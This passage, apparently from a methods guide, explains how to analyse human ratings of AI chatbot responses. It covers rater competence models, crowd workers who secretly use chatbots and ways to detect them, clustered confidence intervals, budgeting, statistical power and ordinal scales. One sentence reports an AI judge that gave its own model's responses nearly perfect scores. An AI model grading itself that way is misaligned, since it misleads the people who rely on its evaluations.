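A limit based on reading speed can also flag legitimate work. CrowdRAG-25's workers spent an average of about 100 seconds on each pair of 250-word responses, including answering seven questions. Reading both responses in full would have taken about two minutes. Some workers may have skimmed, but each response appeared in several pairs, and workers who had already read one did not need to reread it.

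A time limit prevents workers from holding tasks they have abandoned, but it can also make slow readers rush or drop out, including people reading in a second language. A long completion time doesn't prove that a worker was careful, since they may have left the page open while away.

### Estimating competence from the ratings

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), the method behind the competence estimates in CrowdRAG-25, dates from a 2013 paper by Dirk Hovy and colleagues. It assumes that each item has one true answer. A worker either reports that answer or guesses. If *θ* is the worker's competence, the probability of reporting the truth, and *g*(*a*) is how often the worker picks answer *a* when guessing, then

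*P*(worker answers *a* | truth is *t*) = *θ* · [*a* = *t*] + (1 − *θ*) · *g*(*a*)

The square brackets equal 1 if *a* and *t* are the same and 0 otherwise. Neither the true answers nor the competences are known, so the program starts with provisional competences. It uses them to calculate the probability of each possible true answer for every response. It then raises the competence of workers who often gave the probable answers and lowers that of the others, and repeats the two steps until the values stop changing.

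Suppose two workers with a competence of 0.5 give a response a 2, and one with a competence of 0.9 gives it a 4. When they guess, all three choose evenly among the five scores. If the true score is 2, the probability of these ratings is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0072. If it is 4, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.0092. The probabilities for the other three scores add up to 0.0006. If all five scores were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true score is 4 is 0.0092 / 0.0170, or 54 percent, compared with 42 percent for 2, so the more competent worker outweighs the other two.

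MACE is good at detecting raters who guess or always click the same option. It is less suited to scores from 1 to 5 because it treats them as unordered categories, so if the right score is 5, a 4 is as wrong as a 1. In the invented table, raters B and C never differ by more than one point, but they give exactly the same score only once in eight responses. Their scores would give MACE little evidence that they were judging the same thing.

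Alexander Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 method estimates a full set of error rates for each worker, such as how often the worker answers 4 when the truth is 3. It can therefore correct for a worker who is consistently generous. But a five-point scale requires 20 probabilities for each worker, and someone who has rated only 15 responses provides far too little data to estimate them. Both methods can also penalize a careful worker whose reading of the prompt is unusual.

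### Raters who use a chatbot

Workers can now paste a prompt and response into a chatbot and report the score it gives, so researchers unknowingly collect AI ratings instead of human judgments. If the chatbot's scores are a full point higher than people's, the mean rises by a negligible 0.01 when 1 percent of the ratings come from it, but by 0.4 when 40 percent do. This could also favor one model over another, as Peng's AI judge gave nearly perfect scores to its own model's responses. Raters who consult the same chatbot will also tend to agree with each other, so contaminated ratings can look unusually reliable.

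In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that up to 46 percent of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study used AI to summarize abstracts, a tedious task that a chatbot could do in seconds. Estimates in other studies have ranged from 0 to 35 percent, but these studies relied on workers' own reports or on unreliable detection tools, and usually covered a single kind of task.

Sehgal and colleagues observed workers' ChatGPT use more directly. They collected the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. The records covered 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. In 12,564 of these, the worker had sent ChatGPT a message during the task. The researchers used an AI model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer in those exchanges. On a sample of 100 of these submissions,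 the classifications agreed well with a human reader's (kappa 0.76).

Assistance appeared in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.32 percent. The rate showed no detectable increase over more than three years. A submission is a worker's whole contribution to a study, and 40 percent of the assisted ones contained only one exchange with ChatGPT, so the share of individual answers affected was probably lower.

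About 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT at least once, but only 13.5 percent had used it in at least 2 percent of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, 5 percent of the group, accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40 percent. Judging from these figures, the heaviest users used ChatGPT in only about one submission in 20, so a platform that expelled them would also lose a lot of apparently unassisted work.

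The average is less reassuring for a small rating study. If one of 16 raters copies a chatbot throughout, about 6 percent of the ratings are contaminated, while another sample of 16 might contain no such person. The 1 percent figure is also uncertain for Prolific as a whole. It could be too high, because weekly ChatGPT users may get more help from AI than other workers do. But it could also be too low, because 76.5 percent of these users also regularly used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have, and because people who hide their use of AI might be less willing to donate their histories.

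Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. Asked directly, 11.3 percent said they had used AI to help complete a study. Another group received lists of statements, some of which included one about using AI, and reported only how many were true, so no one's individual answer was revealed. Comparing the average counts with and without the AI statement gave an estimate of 14.2 percent. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, so there was no clear evidence that workers hid their AI use when asked directly, though a modest amount of hiding is still possible.

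Researchers on Prolific either rarely caught AI use or rarely penalized it. They approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that broke a clear ban on AI in the instructions and received a payment decision. Bounded answers, such as choices and ratings, appeared in 52.6 percent of the assisted submissions. Prolific's optional AI detector covers only open-ended questions, so it would not check a rating from 1 to 5.

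### Preventing and detecting it

Researchers have few dependable ways to stop crowd workers from using AI. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use in their data, and 31 of the 44 had taken precautions, most often a warning (68 percent) or an attention check (61 percent). About a third had disabled copying and pasting.

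A warning against using chatbots may deter some workers but give others the idea. Blocking copying makes a chatbot less convenient, but a worker can still photograph the screen and then has only one digit to enter. Attention checks offer little protection because a chatbot can follow an instruction to choose 2. Gold questions may even encourage workers who want to save effort to use a chatbot, because it is more likely to pass them than random clicking, which is faster.

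Speed is also an ambiguous clue. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of it. Yet Sehgal and colleagues found that assistance was more common in submissions that took longer. This may be because longer studies have more questions to get help with, rather than because a chatbot slows workers down on the same task. Still, a minimum completion time will catch only the workers whose use of AI makes them unusually fast.

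Workers hired through managed vendors also use AI to do their tasks, despite closer supervision. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which employed more than ten thousand people. Two said that people had lost the work for using AI. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has done so. These accounts don't show how often this happens.

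The projects employed reviewers to check other contractors' work. Their instructions prohibited AI detection tools as unreliable and told them to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They also had to keep their reasons for suspicion from the contractors, who might otherwise learn what to hide. Signs of AI use included repetitive wording and heavy use of dashes. A bare score has no wording to examine, so a vendor might require a written reason for every rating. This would give reviewers more evidence, but a tired rater would be most tempted to use a chatbot for this part of the job.

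Raters also give bad ratings without using AI. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Gold questions work well for catching this, as long as the contractor can't recognize them.

### Comparing raters with a chatbot

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to detect workers who use chatbots to do their rating, based on the ratings alone. Researchers have a chatbot rate the same responses, then measure how much workers agree beyond what the chatbot's ratings can explain. The method builds on peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers fit those of others.

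Suppose half of the responses that the chatbot rated as good do what the user meant, and careful raters judge each response correctly 80 percent of the time. Two careful raters then agree about the same response in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of cases. Their answers about two different responses from this group match only 50 percent of the time. The method subtracts the second figure from the first, which gives a score of 0.18.

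Two workers who copy the chatbot call every response in this group good. Their ratings match 100 percent of the time when they rate the same response and 100 percent of the time when they rate different ones, so their score is 0. A worker who copies the chatbot and is paired with a careful rater also scores 0, because both figures are 50 percent. Counting only agreements on the same response would have made the two copiers look like the best raters in the study.

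Real chatbots don't always give the same answer, so two workers who use the same one can still agree in ways that the researchers' own output from it doesn't capture. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that this remaining agreement was usually above zero, but when the researchers used the same model as the cheaters, it was weaker than the agreement between people. Copied ratings could be harder to identify if the researchers used a different model.

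The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons in which Prolific workers had marked their preference between AI responses on a five-point scale. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters that copied GPT-4, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. The new method averaged 85 percent, compared with 65 to 70 percent for four alternatives, including the Dawid–Skene method at 68 percent.

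Even at 85 percent, some real workers scored lower than the average cheater, so a low score alone is weak grounds for refusing to pay someone. The test also assumed that all the original workers were honest, and its cheaters behaved more simply than many people would. A worker who uses a chatbot only for difficult cases would be harder to find. The average worker in this dataset had rated about 180 pairs, so the method had far more data per worker than the 15 or 20 responses in many Prolific studies.

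The method may also become less effective as chatbots improve. It gives careful workers credit only for agreement that the chatbot's ratings don't already explain. Before this adjustment, GPT-4's preferences were more closely related to a human rater's than two experts' preferences were to each other. If a newer model could predict human ratings almost perfectly, honest raters and those copying the model would both score close to zero.

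## From ratings to a mean with a 95 percent confidence interval

The 24 invented ratings in the table have a mean of 3.83, but a second study with new prompts and new raters would probably give a different mean. The 95 percent confidence interval around the mean allows for this variation.

### What the interval covers

The true mean is the average rating researchers would get if every eligible rater scored responses to every prompt of the relevant kind. If they repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true mean. People often take the 95 percent to be the probability that one particular interval contains it. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that this interpretation describes a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics. Calculating a credible interval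 requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the study.

The interval shows the uncertainty in the mean, not the range of individual ratings. The simplest calculation for the invented table gives an interval of 3.35 to 4.31, and only seven of the 24 ratings, the 4s, fall inside it. With thousands of ratings, the interval would be very narrow, but individual ratings would still run from 1 to 5.

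The confidence interval also accounts only for sampling error, the chance variation in which ratings were sampled. A leading question that added 0.3 to every rating would move the whole interval up by 0.3 without widening it.

### The textbook formula

Suppose a study has *n* independent ratings from a population with standard deviation σ. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the ratings has variance *n*σ². Dividing the sum by *n* gives the mean and divides the variance by *n*². The variance of the mean is therefore σ²/*n*, and its square root, σ/√*n*, is the standard error.

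By the central limit theorem, the mean of many independent ratings approximately follows a normal distribution, even if the ratings themselves don't. About 95 percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. Researchers don't know σ, so they use the standard deviation (SD) of their own ratings:

mean ± 1.96 × SD/√*n*

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this formula for language model tests with independent questions. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from an unseen, infinite population. This assumption is reasonable for prompts drawn at random from a service's logs, but harder to justify for prompts that researchers wrote themselves, because it is unclear what population they represent.

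The 24 ratings have a standard deviation of 1.20, so the standard error is 1.20/√24 = 0.25 and the interval is 3.35 to 4.31. But the ratings aren't independent, because one rater's score for a response helps predict the other raters' scores for it. For example, rater A gave response 5 a 1, and raters B and C also gave it low scores.

A simple correction is to average the three ratings of each response first and treat the eight averages as the data. Their standard deviation is 1.11, so the standard error is 1.11/√8 = 0.39. Eight values are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, so researchers replace 1.96 with a larger number from the *t* distribution. That number is 2.365 for 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of averages. The interval becomes 2.90 to 4.76, nearly twice as wide as before.

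### Clustering

The first interval was too narrow because of clustering. Ratings of the same response resemble each other, so a second or third rating adds less information than a rating of a new response. If raters always agreed, the table would contain eight scores, each copied three times, and the textbook formula would treat all 24 as independent.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a mean:

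design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of ratings per response and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between responses. In the invented table ρ is about 0.70, so the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.70 = 2.4, and the 24 ratings carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

Prompts can also be clustered, for example when several come from the same user or template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on a school mathematics test in which each template produces many versions of a problem. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and intervals that treated the 100 problems as independent contained the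 true score only 51 percent of the time. The test scored answers as right or wrong, but the same arithmetic applies to ratings, so 300 prompts from 30 users could give a much less precise mean than 300 from 300 users.

### Separating prompts from raters

Averaging within each response deals with ratings that share a response, but ratings can also share a rater. If every rater scores one response to every prompt, the variance of the overall mean is

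σ²(prompt)/*P* + σ²(rater)/*R* + σ²(residual)/(*PR*)

where *P* is the number of prompts and *R* the number of raters. The first variance measures how much responses to different prompts differ in quality, the second how much raters differ in generosity. The residual is what remains, such as one rater's unusual reading of one prompt.

For the invented table, the estimated variances are 1.09 for prompts, 0.01 for raters and 0.45 for the residual. With eight prompts and three raters, the three terms are 0.136, 0.004 and 0.019, and the standard error is 0.40. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight prompts. The estimate of rater variance is very imprecise, though, because the table has only three raters.

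Differences between raters can be much larger. With three raters and the rater variance of 0.225 from Hota and Jokinen, the rater term would be 0.225 / 3 = 0.075. The standard error could then never fall below √0.075 ≈ 0.27, however many prompts were rated.

The formula comes from generalizability theory, which splits the variation in scores by its source. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to ratings by language models, separates errors that change the order of responses from errors that shift all the scores up or down. A generous rater causes the second kind, which hardly matters for ranking responses that the same people rated but directly affects a claim that a model averages 3.83.

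### Clustered standard errors and the bootstrap

Averaging first works well when every response has the same number of ratings. Clustered standard errors also work when the number varies. To calculate one, the researcher subtracts the overall mean from each rating, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each total, adds the squares, divides by *n*² and takes the square root. When ratings in a cluster differ from the overall mean in the same direction, their differences add up instead of cancelling out, which makes the standard error larger.

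Miller gives a close variant of this formula and applies it to real results on three tests with groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, it was only 10 percent larger than the ordinary one, so researchers can't use one factor to correct for clustering on every test.

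For the invented table, clustering by response gives a standard error of 0.37. This is slightly less than the 0.39 from averaging first, because the formula has no correction for a small number of clusters. With 1.96 as the multiplier, the interval would be 3.11 to 4.56, which is still too narrow for eight responses.

The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. To bootstrap by prompt, a computer draws eight responses at random from the table, allowing repeats, and keeps all three ratings of each. It calculates the mean, repeats this several thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the means. The unit that the computer draws determines what the interval covers:

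| What the computer resamples | Standard error | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | 0.24 | Ignores clustering |
| Raters | 0.12 | New raters, same eight responses |
| Responses | 0.37 | New prompts, same three raters |
| Responses and raters | 0.40 | New prompts and new raters |

The figure of 0.12 is calculated correctly, but it applies only to a narrow question about these eight responses. It is also unreliable because, with three raters, one draw in nine consists of the same person three times.

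Many published analyses resample each item's ratings separately, as if each item had a new set of raters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the effect of this on 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated a good model and a slightly worse one, then tested whether the data could tell them apart. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the *p*-value was 0.019 when they ignored that the same raters recurred across conversations and 0.045 when they accounted for it. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equal, so ignoring the repeated raters made the evidence look stronger than it was.

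The effect was larger for social media comments that workers had rated in batches of 20, a common arrangement on crowd platforms. Pandita and colleagues needed 500 ratings to detect the difference in accuracy when they ignored the batches, but 2,500 when they resampled whole batches.

Neither method can make up for having very few clusters. When Qiu bootstrapped whole templates, the intervals contained the true score 93 percent of the time with 20 templates but only 85 percent with 10. In a test of programming tasks that all came from one software project, the intervals never contained the true score, because there was no second project to resample. Qiu then took ρ from earlier data and multiplied the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, which raised coverage to between 93 and 98 percent on the more concentrated samples of mathematics problems. A team that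 runs similar rating studies every month could estimate ρ from its old ratings and do the same.

Researchers can use existing software for these calculations. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for clustered and paired comparisons of language models, and notes that all its methods are decades old.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the separate variances directly, even when each rater sees only some of the responses. In its simplest form, it describes a rating as

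score = overall mean + prompt effect + rater effect + residual

The software estimates how much the prompt and rater effects vary, then uses those variances to calculate the standard error of the mean. Researchers can add terms for the AI model or the type of prompt.

Hota and Jokinen analyzed their ratings this way. Their 84 raters each scored 20 of 300 responses, which makes 1,680 ratings if none are missing. For relevance, their variances give terms of 0.091/300 for responses, 0.225/84 for raters and 0.538/1,680 for the residual. The sum is 0.0033 and its square root is 0.057, close to the standard error of 0.061 that they report. Treating the ratings as independent would have given a standard error of about 0.025.

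Differences between raters account for about 80 percent of that variance, so the researchers needed more raters to improve precision. In the invented table, more prompts would have helped most.

### Splitting a budget between prompts and raters

Researchers collecting 24 ratings could get three for each of eight prompts or one for each of 24 prompts. If we ignore differences between raters, the variances from the invented table give a standard error of 0.39 with eight prompts and √((1.09 + 0.45)/24) = 0.25 with 24. The 0.25 matches the textbook formula's first result because that formula would have been correct if each rating had come from a different prompt.

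If new prompts cost nothing extra, collecting one rating per prompt gives the most precise mean, because the residual term depends only on the total number of ratings, while the prompt term shrinks with every new prompt. But with one rating per prompt, researchers cannot measure agreement, which is also true of first-party ratings.

A study can keep some of both advantages by collecting extra ratings for only part of the sample. With 300 ratings and the same variances, 300 prompts with one rating each give a standard error of 0.07, and 100 prompts with three each give 0.11. Collecting three ratings for 50 prompts and one for another 150 gives a standard error of about 0.09, and researchers can use the 50 prompts to estimate agreement.

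The calculation changes if prompts are expensive. Let *c* be the cost of a new prompt and its response divided by the cost of one rating. The most efficient number of ratings per response is then

√(*c* × σ²(residual)/σ²(prompt))

With the table's variances, three ratings per response are best only if a prompt costs about 22 times as much as a rating. Prompts from a log are nearly free, but users in the ToMigo study earned £4 per design idea. If a third-party rating costs 30 pence, an idea costs about 13 times as much, and the formula gives two ratings per design.

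Several studies support spreading the ratings across more items. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators give nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations. They simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and checked how often two studies ranked the translation systems consistently. They recommend one rating per item, so the budget covers as many items as possible, but warn that the best choice may differ when raters are noisier. Crowd workers could well be noisier than professional translators.

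*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for labels of people's emotions. Spreading the budget over more items did better in all 15 budget settings, and significantly better in 14. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labeling new items can be better than relabeling old ones when the budget is large enough.

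Other researchers recommend collecting more ratings per item instead. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings based on real datasets of offensive and toxic comments. They found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be better than fewer ratings each for more items. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough if each item had more than ten.

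These studies tested how well a model's output matches the human ratings of each item, rather than measuring an average rating. One measure Homan and colleagues used is the distance between a model's average score for an item and the human average. Random error in the human average, whether upward or downward, usually makes a good model look further away, so errors on different items don't cancel as they do in a plain mean. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments that most raters call toxic, one by a wider margin than the other. Detecting that difference requires several ratings per comment, but a study that only needs a model's average score doesn't have to detect it.

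Even within the work of Homan and colleagues, the result depends on the measure. When they counted the items on which one model came closer than the other to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

A trial run may be worth the cost when researchers can't predict how best to split a budget between more inputs and more raters per input. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of whether written explanations describe what a neuron in an AI system responds to, used a trial on Mechanical Turk to compare the expected error at different budgets. Two raters per input were best with one method of combining answers, and one rater was best with another. At the study's budget, one and two raters were almost equally good, and the researchers chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per neuron.

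### Small samples and scores near the top

A *t* interval for eight averages assumes they come from a roughly normal distribution, and a scale that stops at 5 often breaks this assumption. Suppose 20 responses each receive one rating, 19 of them a 5 and the other a 4. The mean is 4.95 and the interval is 4.85 to 5.05, which includes impossible scores. If all 20 receive a 5, the standard deviation is 0 and the interval shrinks to exactly 5, even though the true mean is still uncertain.

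A bootstrap interval never goes above 5, but it still has zero width in the second case, because every resample contains only 5s. A better option is to report the share of responses with the top score. For proportions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays within 0 and 100 percent and doesn't shrink to zero width. For 20 top scores out of 20, it runs from 84 to 100 percent. Twenty perfect scores are therefore compatible with a true mean as low as about 4.36, which would result if 84 percent of responses deserved a 5 and the rest deserved a 1.

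These problems persist in larger samples than researchers might expect. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and known true scores. With 100 questions, 95 percent intervals from the textbook formula contained the true score 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they did considerably worse. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95 percent. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the textbook formula with fewer than a few hundred questions, but they deliberately give no exact threshold.

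The simulations used a wide range of true scores, including some near 0 and 100 percent, where the formula works worst. It would probably work better for a study with 100 prompts and a mean of 3.5. But many current models get mostly 4s and 5s, so their averages are near the top of the scale.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a second model responds to the same eight prompts and the same three raters score its responses. Model X below is the model from the invented table.

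| Prompt | Model X | Model Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4.67 | 5.00 | −0.33 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3.67 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 3.83 | 3.50 | 0.33 |

The intervals for model X (2.90 to 4.76) and model Y (2.43 to 4.57) overlap almost completely. If the models had responded to different prompts, the interval for the difference would be −0.96 to 1.62, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the study found no difference.

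But both models got lower ratings on the same prompts. The differences in the last column remove that shared variation, and their standard deviation is only 0.36. The standard error is 0.36/√8 = 0.13, and the interval for the mean difference is 0.04 to 0.63. Model X is therefore probably better on prompts like these, at least in these raters' opinion.

Pairing helps more when the two models' scores are more closely correlated. If both sets of scores have the same variance and a correlation of *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*. The correlation in the table is 0.97, which is probably higher than it would be for real scores. In an example with a correlation of 0.5, Miller says pairing reduces the variance by a third, but Miller's formula gives a half.

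Riley and colleagues found that system rankings were also more stable when the same rater scored every system's output for a given input, and they strongly recommend this arrangement.

Even for two independent samples, overlapping intervals don't show that the models are equal. Suppose two means are 3.80 and 4.10, each with a standard error of 0.10. Their intervals, 3.60 to 4.00 and 3.90 to 4.30, overlap. But the standard error of the difference is √(0.10² + 0.10²) = 0.14, less than the sum of the two standard errors, so the interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.58, which excludes zero. To argue that two models are practically equal, researchers should decide in advance how small a difference they would ignore, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin, as the ToMigo study did.

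### Statistical power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. For a paired comparison with the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of prompts needed is approximately

7.85 × (variance of the paired differences)/(smallest difference worth detecting)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², calculated from unrounded values, where 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. Suppose the smallest difference of interest is 0.2 of a point, the variances match the invented table, and the true quality of the two models' responses has a correlation of 0.5. With one rating per response, the study needs about 390 prompts. With three ratings per response, it needs about 270 prompts, but the number of ratings per model rises from about 390 to more than 800.

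Few older studies were this large. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card and colleagues, 2020) examined 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference on language technology. In 69 percent of them, people rated 100 items or fewer. Simulations based on several large sets of ratings suggested that, in typical conditions, 100 items with three workers each could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more on a five-point scale. Even when ratings varied less than usual, detecting a difference of 0.2 points with 100 items required at least ten ratings per item.

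*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found the same problem in evaluations of news summaries. When two systems differed only slightly in quality, a test on 100 summaries had a power of about 20 percent, and a test on 500 had about 50 percent. A small study that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If a small study does find a significant difference, its estimate is probably too large, because only an exaggerated difference would have reached significance.

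Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item, which seems to conflict with the advice to collect one rating per prompt. But the studies they surveyed most often used only three workers in total, and their simulations allowed a worker to favor one model's responses over another's. That preference doesn't cancel out when the same worker rates both models. Dividing the prompts among many workers reduces the risk that such preferences will skew the results, even if each prompt still gets one rating.

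### What a paper should report

In 2022, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cited a survey in which only 23 percent of papers on text generation reported a statistical significance test. A checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks authors to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. It also asks whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error, and warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper does not explain how it calculated its error bars.

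For a rating study, readers need a few more details:

- where the prompts and raters came from
- how many prompts, responses, raters and ratings there were, and who rated what
- which ratings the analysis treated as related, or which unit the bootstrap resampled
- for a comparison, whether the models shared prompts and raters, with an interval for the difference

Hota and Jokinen provide nearly all of this, including the variances. Their interval for average relevance is 3.95 to 4.20. Readers can also see that the analysis allows for ratings that share a rater or a response but not for responses that share a prompt. The 300 responses came from only 30 prompts, ten for each, so the interval may be too narrow for a claim about new prompts. The comparison between the two kinds of response is less affected because both used the same prompts.

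*Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares feedback from ChatGPT with feedback from people. Test-takers rated both kinds from 1 to 5 without being told which was which, and the planned analysis gives a mean and a 95 percent confidence interval for each. Because the same people rated both, an interval for the paired difference would be more informative. The goal is to find out whether ChatGPT's feedback seems human-like, and two overlapping intervals can't establish that.

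*Clarify User Expertise* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to what the user knows, uses paired differences. It combines each participant's scores within each of two conditions, then subtracts one combined score from the other, which avoids treating one person's ratings as independent. Its error bars are bootstrap intervals, whose meaning depends on whether the bootstrap resampled participants, conversations or individual ratings.

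The design of *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows why the number of ratings alone can mislead. Each participant rated 620 responses (ten models' answers to 62 questions), which took about 60 hours. Each model's average depends on the same 62 questions, however many people took part. The participants had practiced together and discussed what the scale points meant, so their scores probably differ less than those of people who had never met. An interval based on those differences would describe how the average might change with other raters from the same training session, not with a new group trained by someone else.

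## When averaging ordered categories misleads

Changing one of the invented ratings from 1 to 2 raises their mean by the same amount as changing one from 4 to 5, even though the two improvements may well differ in size. Under the anchors for the landlord email, the first change turns a useless response into a relevant one that still leaves the user to write most of the email, while the second saves the user a small correction.

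Researchers have argued for decades about how much this matters. Critics of averaging say that only the order of the labels is meaningful, so 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would do as well as 1 to 5. Defenders reply that means are easy to read, people seem to use scales fairly evenly, and large differences remain under most relabellings. Jones (2021) cites a 1983 study to support using ordinary linear models for scales with at least five points, but adds that more recent work has shown serious errors.

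*Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reports that researchers largely agree they should not analyze answers to a single question as if the steps between answer options were equal, but many still do. Syiem and Velloso reviewed 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that 319 of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data assumed equal steps.

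### A reversal

Suppose half of model A's ratings are 2s and half are 5s, while 40 percent of model B's are 3s and 60 percent are 4s. Model B has the higher average, 3.6 to 3.5.

Now suppose raters reserve the top score for exceptional responses, so that the step from 4 to 5 is twice as large as the others. A 5 should then count as 6. Model A's average rises to 4.0, while model B's stays at 3.6 because it has no 5s. Model A now ranks higher, although the raters' answers are the same. Any value above 5.2 for the top score would put model A ahead.

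A rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, gives a third result. If you draw one rating from each model at random, A's is higher whenever it is a 5 and lower whenever it is a 2, so each model wins half the time and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test would treat them as tied. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a common choice for paired ratings, still relies on equal steps between categories, because it subtracts one score from the other before ranking the differences. The paired differences between models X and Y in the previous section relied on equal steps too.

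### When relabelling cannot change the order

To see whether a result depends on the labels, compare the share of ratings at or above each score.

| Score | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or higher | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3 or higher | 50% | 100% | −50 points |
| 4 or higher | 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | +50 points |

A mean is the value of the lowest label plus the size of each step times the share of ratings that get past it. If *d*₁ to *d*₄ are the sizes of the four steps, the difference between the two means is therefore

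0 × *d*₁ − 0.5*d*₂ − 0.1*d*₃ + 0.5*d*₄

This equals −0.1 with four steps of 1, and +0.4 if the last step is doubled. The order can reverse because the last column of the table contains both positive and negative numbers. If model A were at or above model B at every threshold and strictly above it at one or more, which statisticians call stochastic dominance, no choice of positive step sizes could put B ahead.

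Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for dominance before comparing averages. In one of their examples, a March 2020 survey, more than 11,000 Americans rated President Trump's and their state officials' responses to the coronavirus. Trump got slightly more ratings of "excellent" (24 percent against 21) but far fewer of "good" or better (49 percent against 70), so neither dominated. This crossing disappeared when Schnuerch and colleagues separated Republicans from Democrats, because each party had a consistent preference. A crossing in a study of AI responses could have a similar cause, such as a model that handles coding requests very well and personal advice badly.

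In a small study, the shares may also cross by chance, or fail to cross when they would in a larger study. Schnuerch and colleagues provide a Bayesian test that compares the evidence for dominance with the evidence for a more complicated pattern.

### How uneven the steps are

Some relabellings are implausible. To find out how people space the points on a scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked 1,127 Prolific participants in the United States and the United Kingdom to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then move sliders along a line to show how far apart they had considered the scores to be.

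Kaiser and Lepinteur measured how uneven the steps were by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its maximum possible value. The result is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The average was about 0.17 among participants who passed the checks, and other methods mostly gave values between 0.12 and 0.17, so people's scales were somewhat uneven.

On this measure, counting a 5 as 6 in the example above gives an unevenness of 0.20, only a little more than average. Steps of 1.00, 0.91, 0.99 and 1.10, with an unevenness of only 0.04, would be enough to make the two models tie. Model B's lead of 0.1 is very fragile, although it would grow if raters saw the last step as smaller than the others. These comparisons are rough, because rating one's own life on an 11-point scale differs from rating a chatbot's response on a five-point one.

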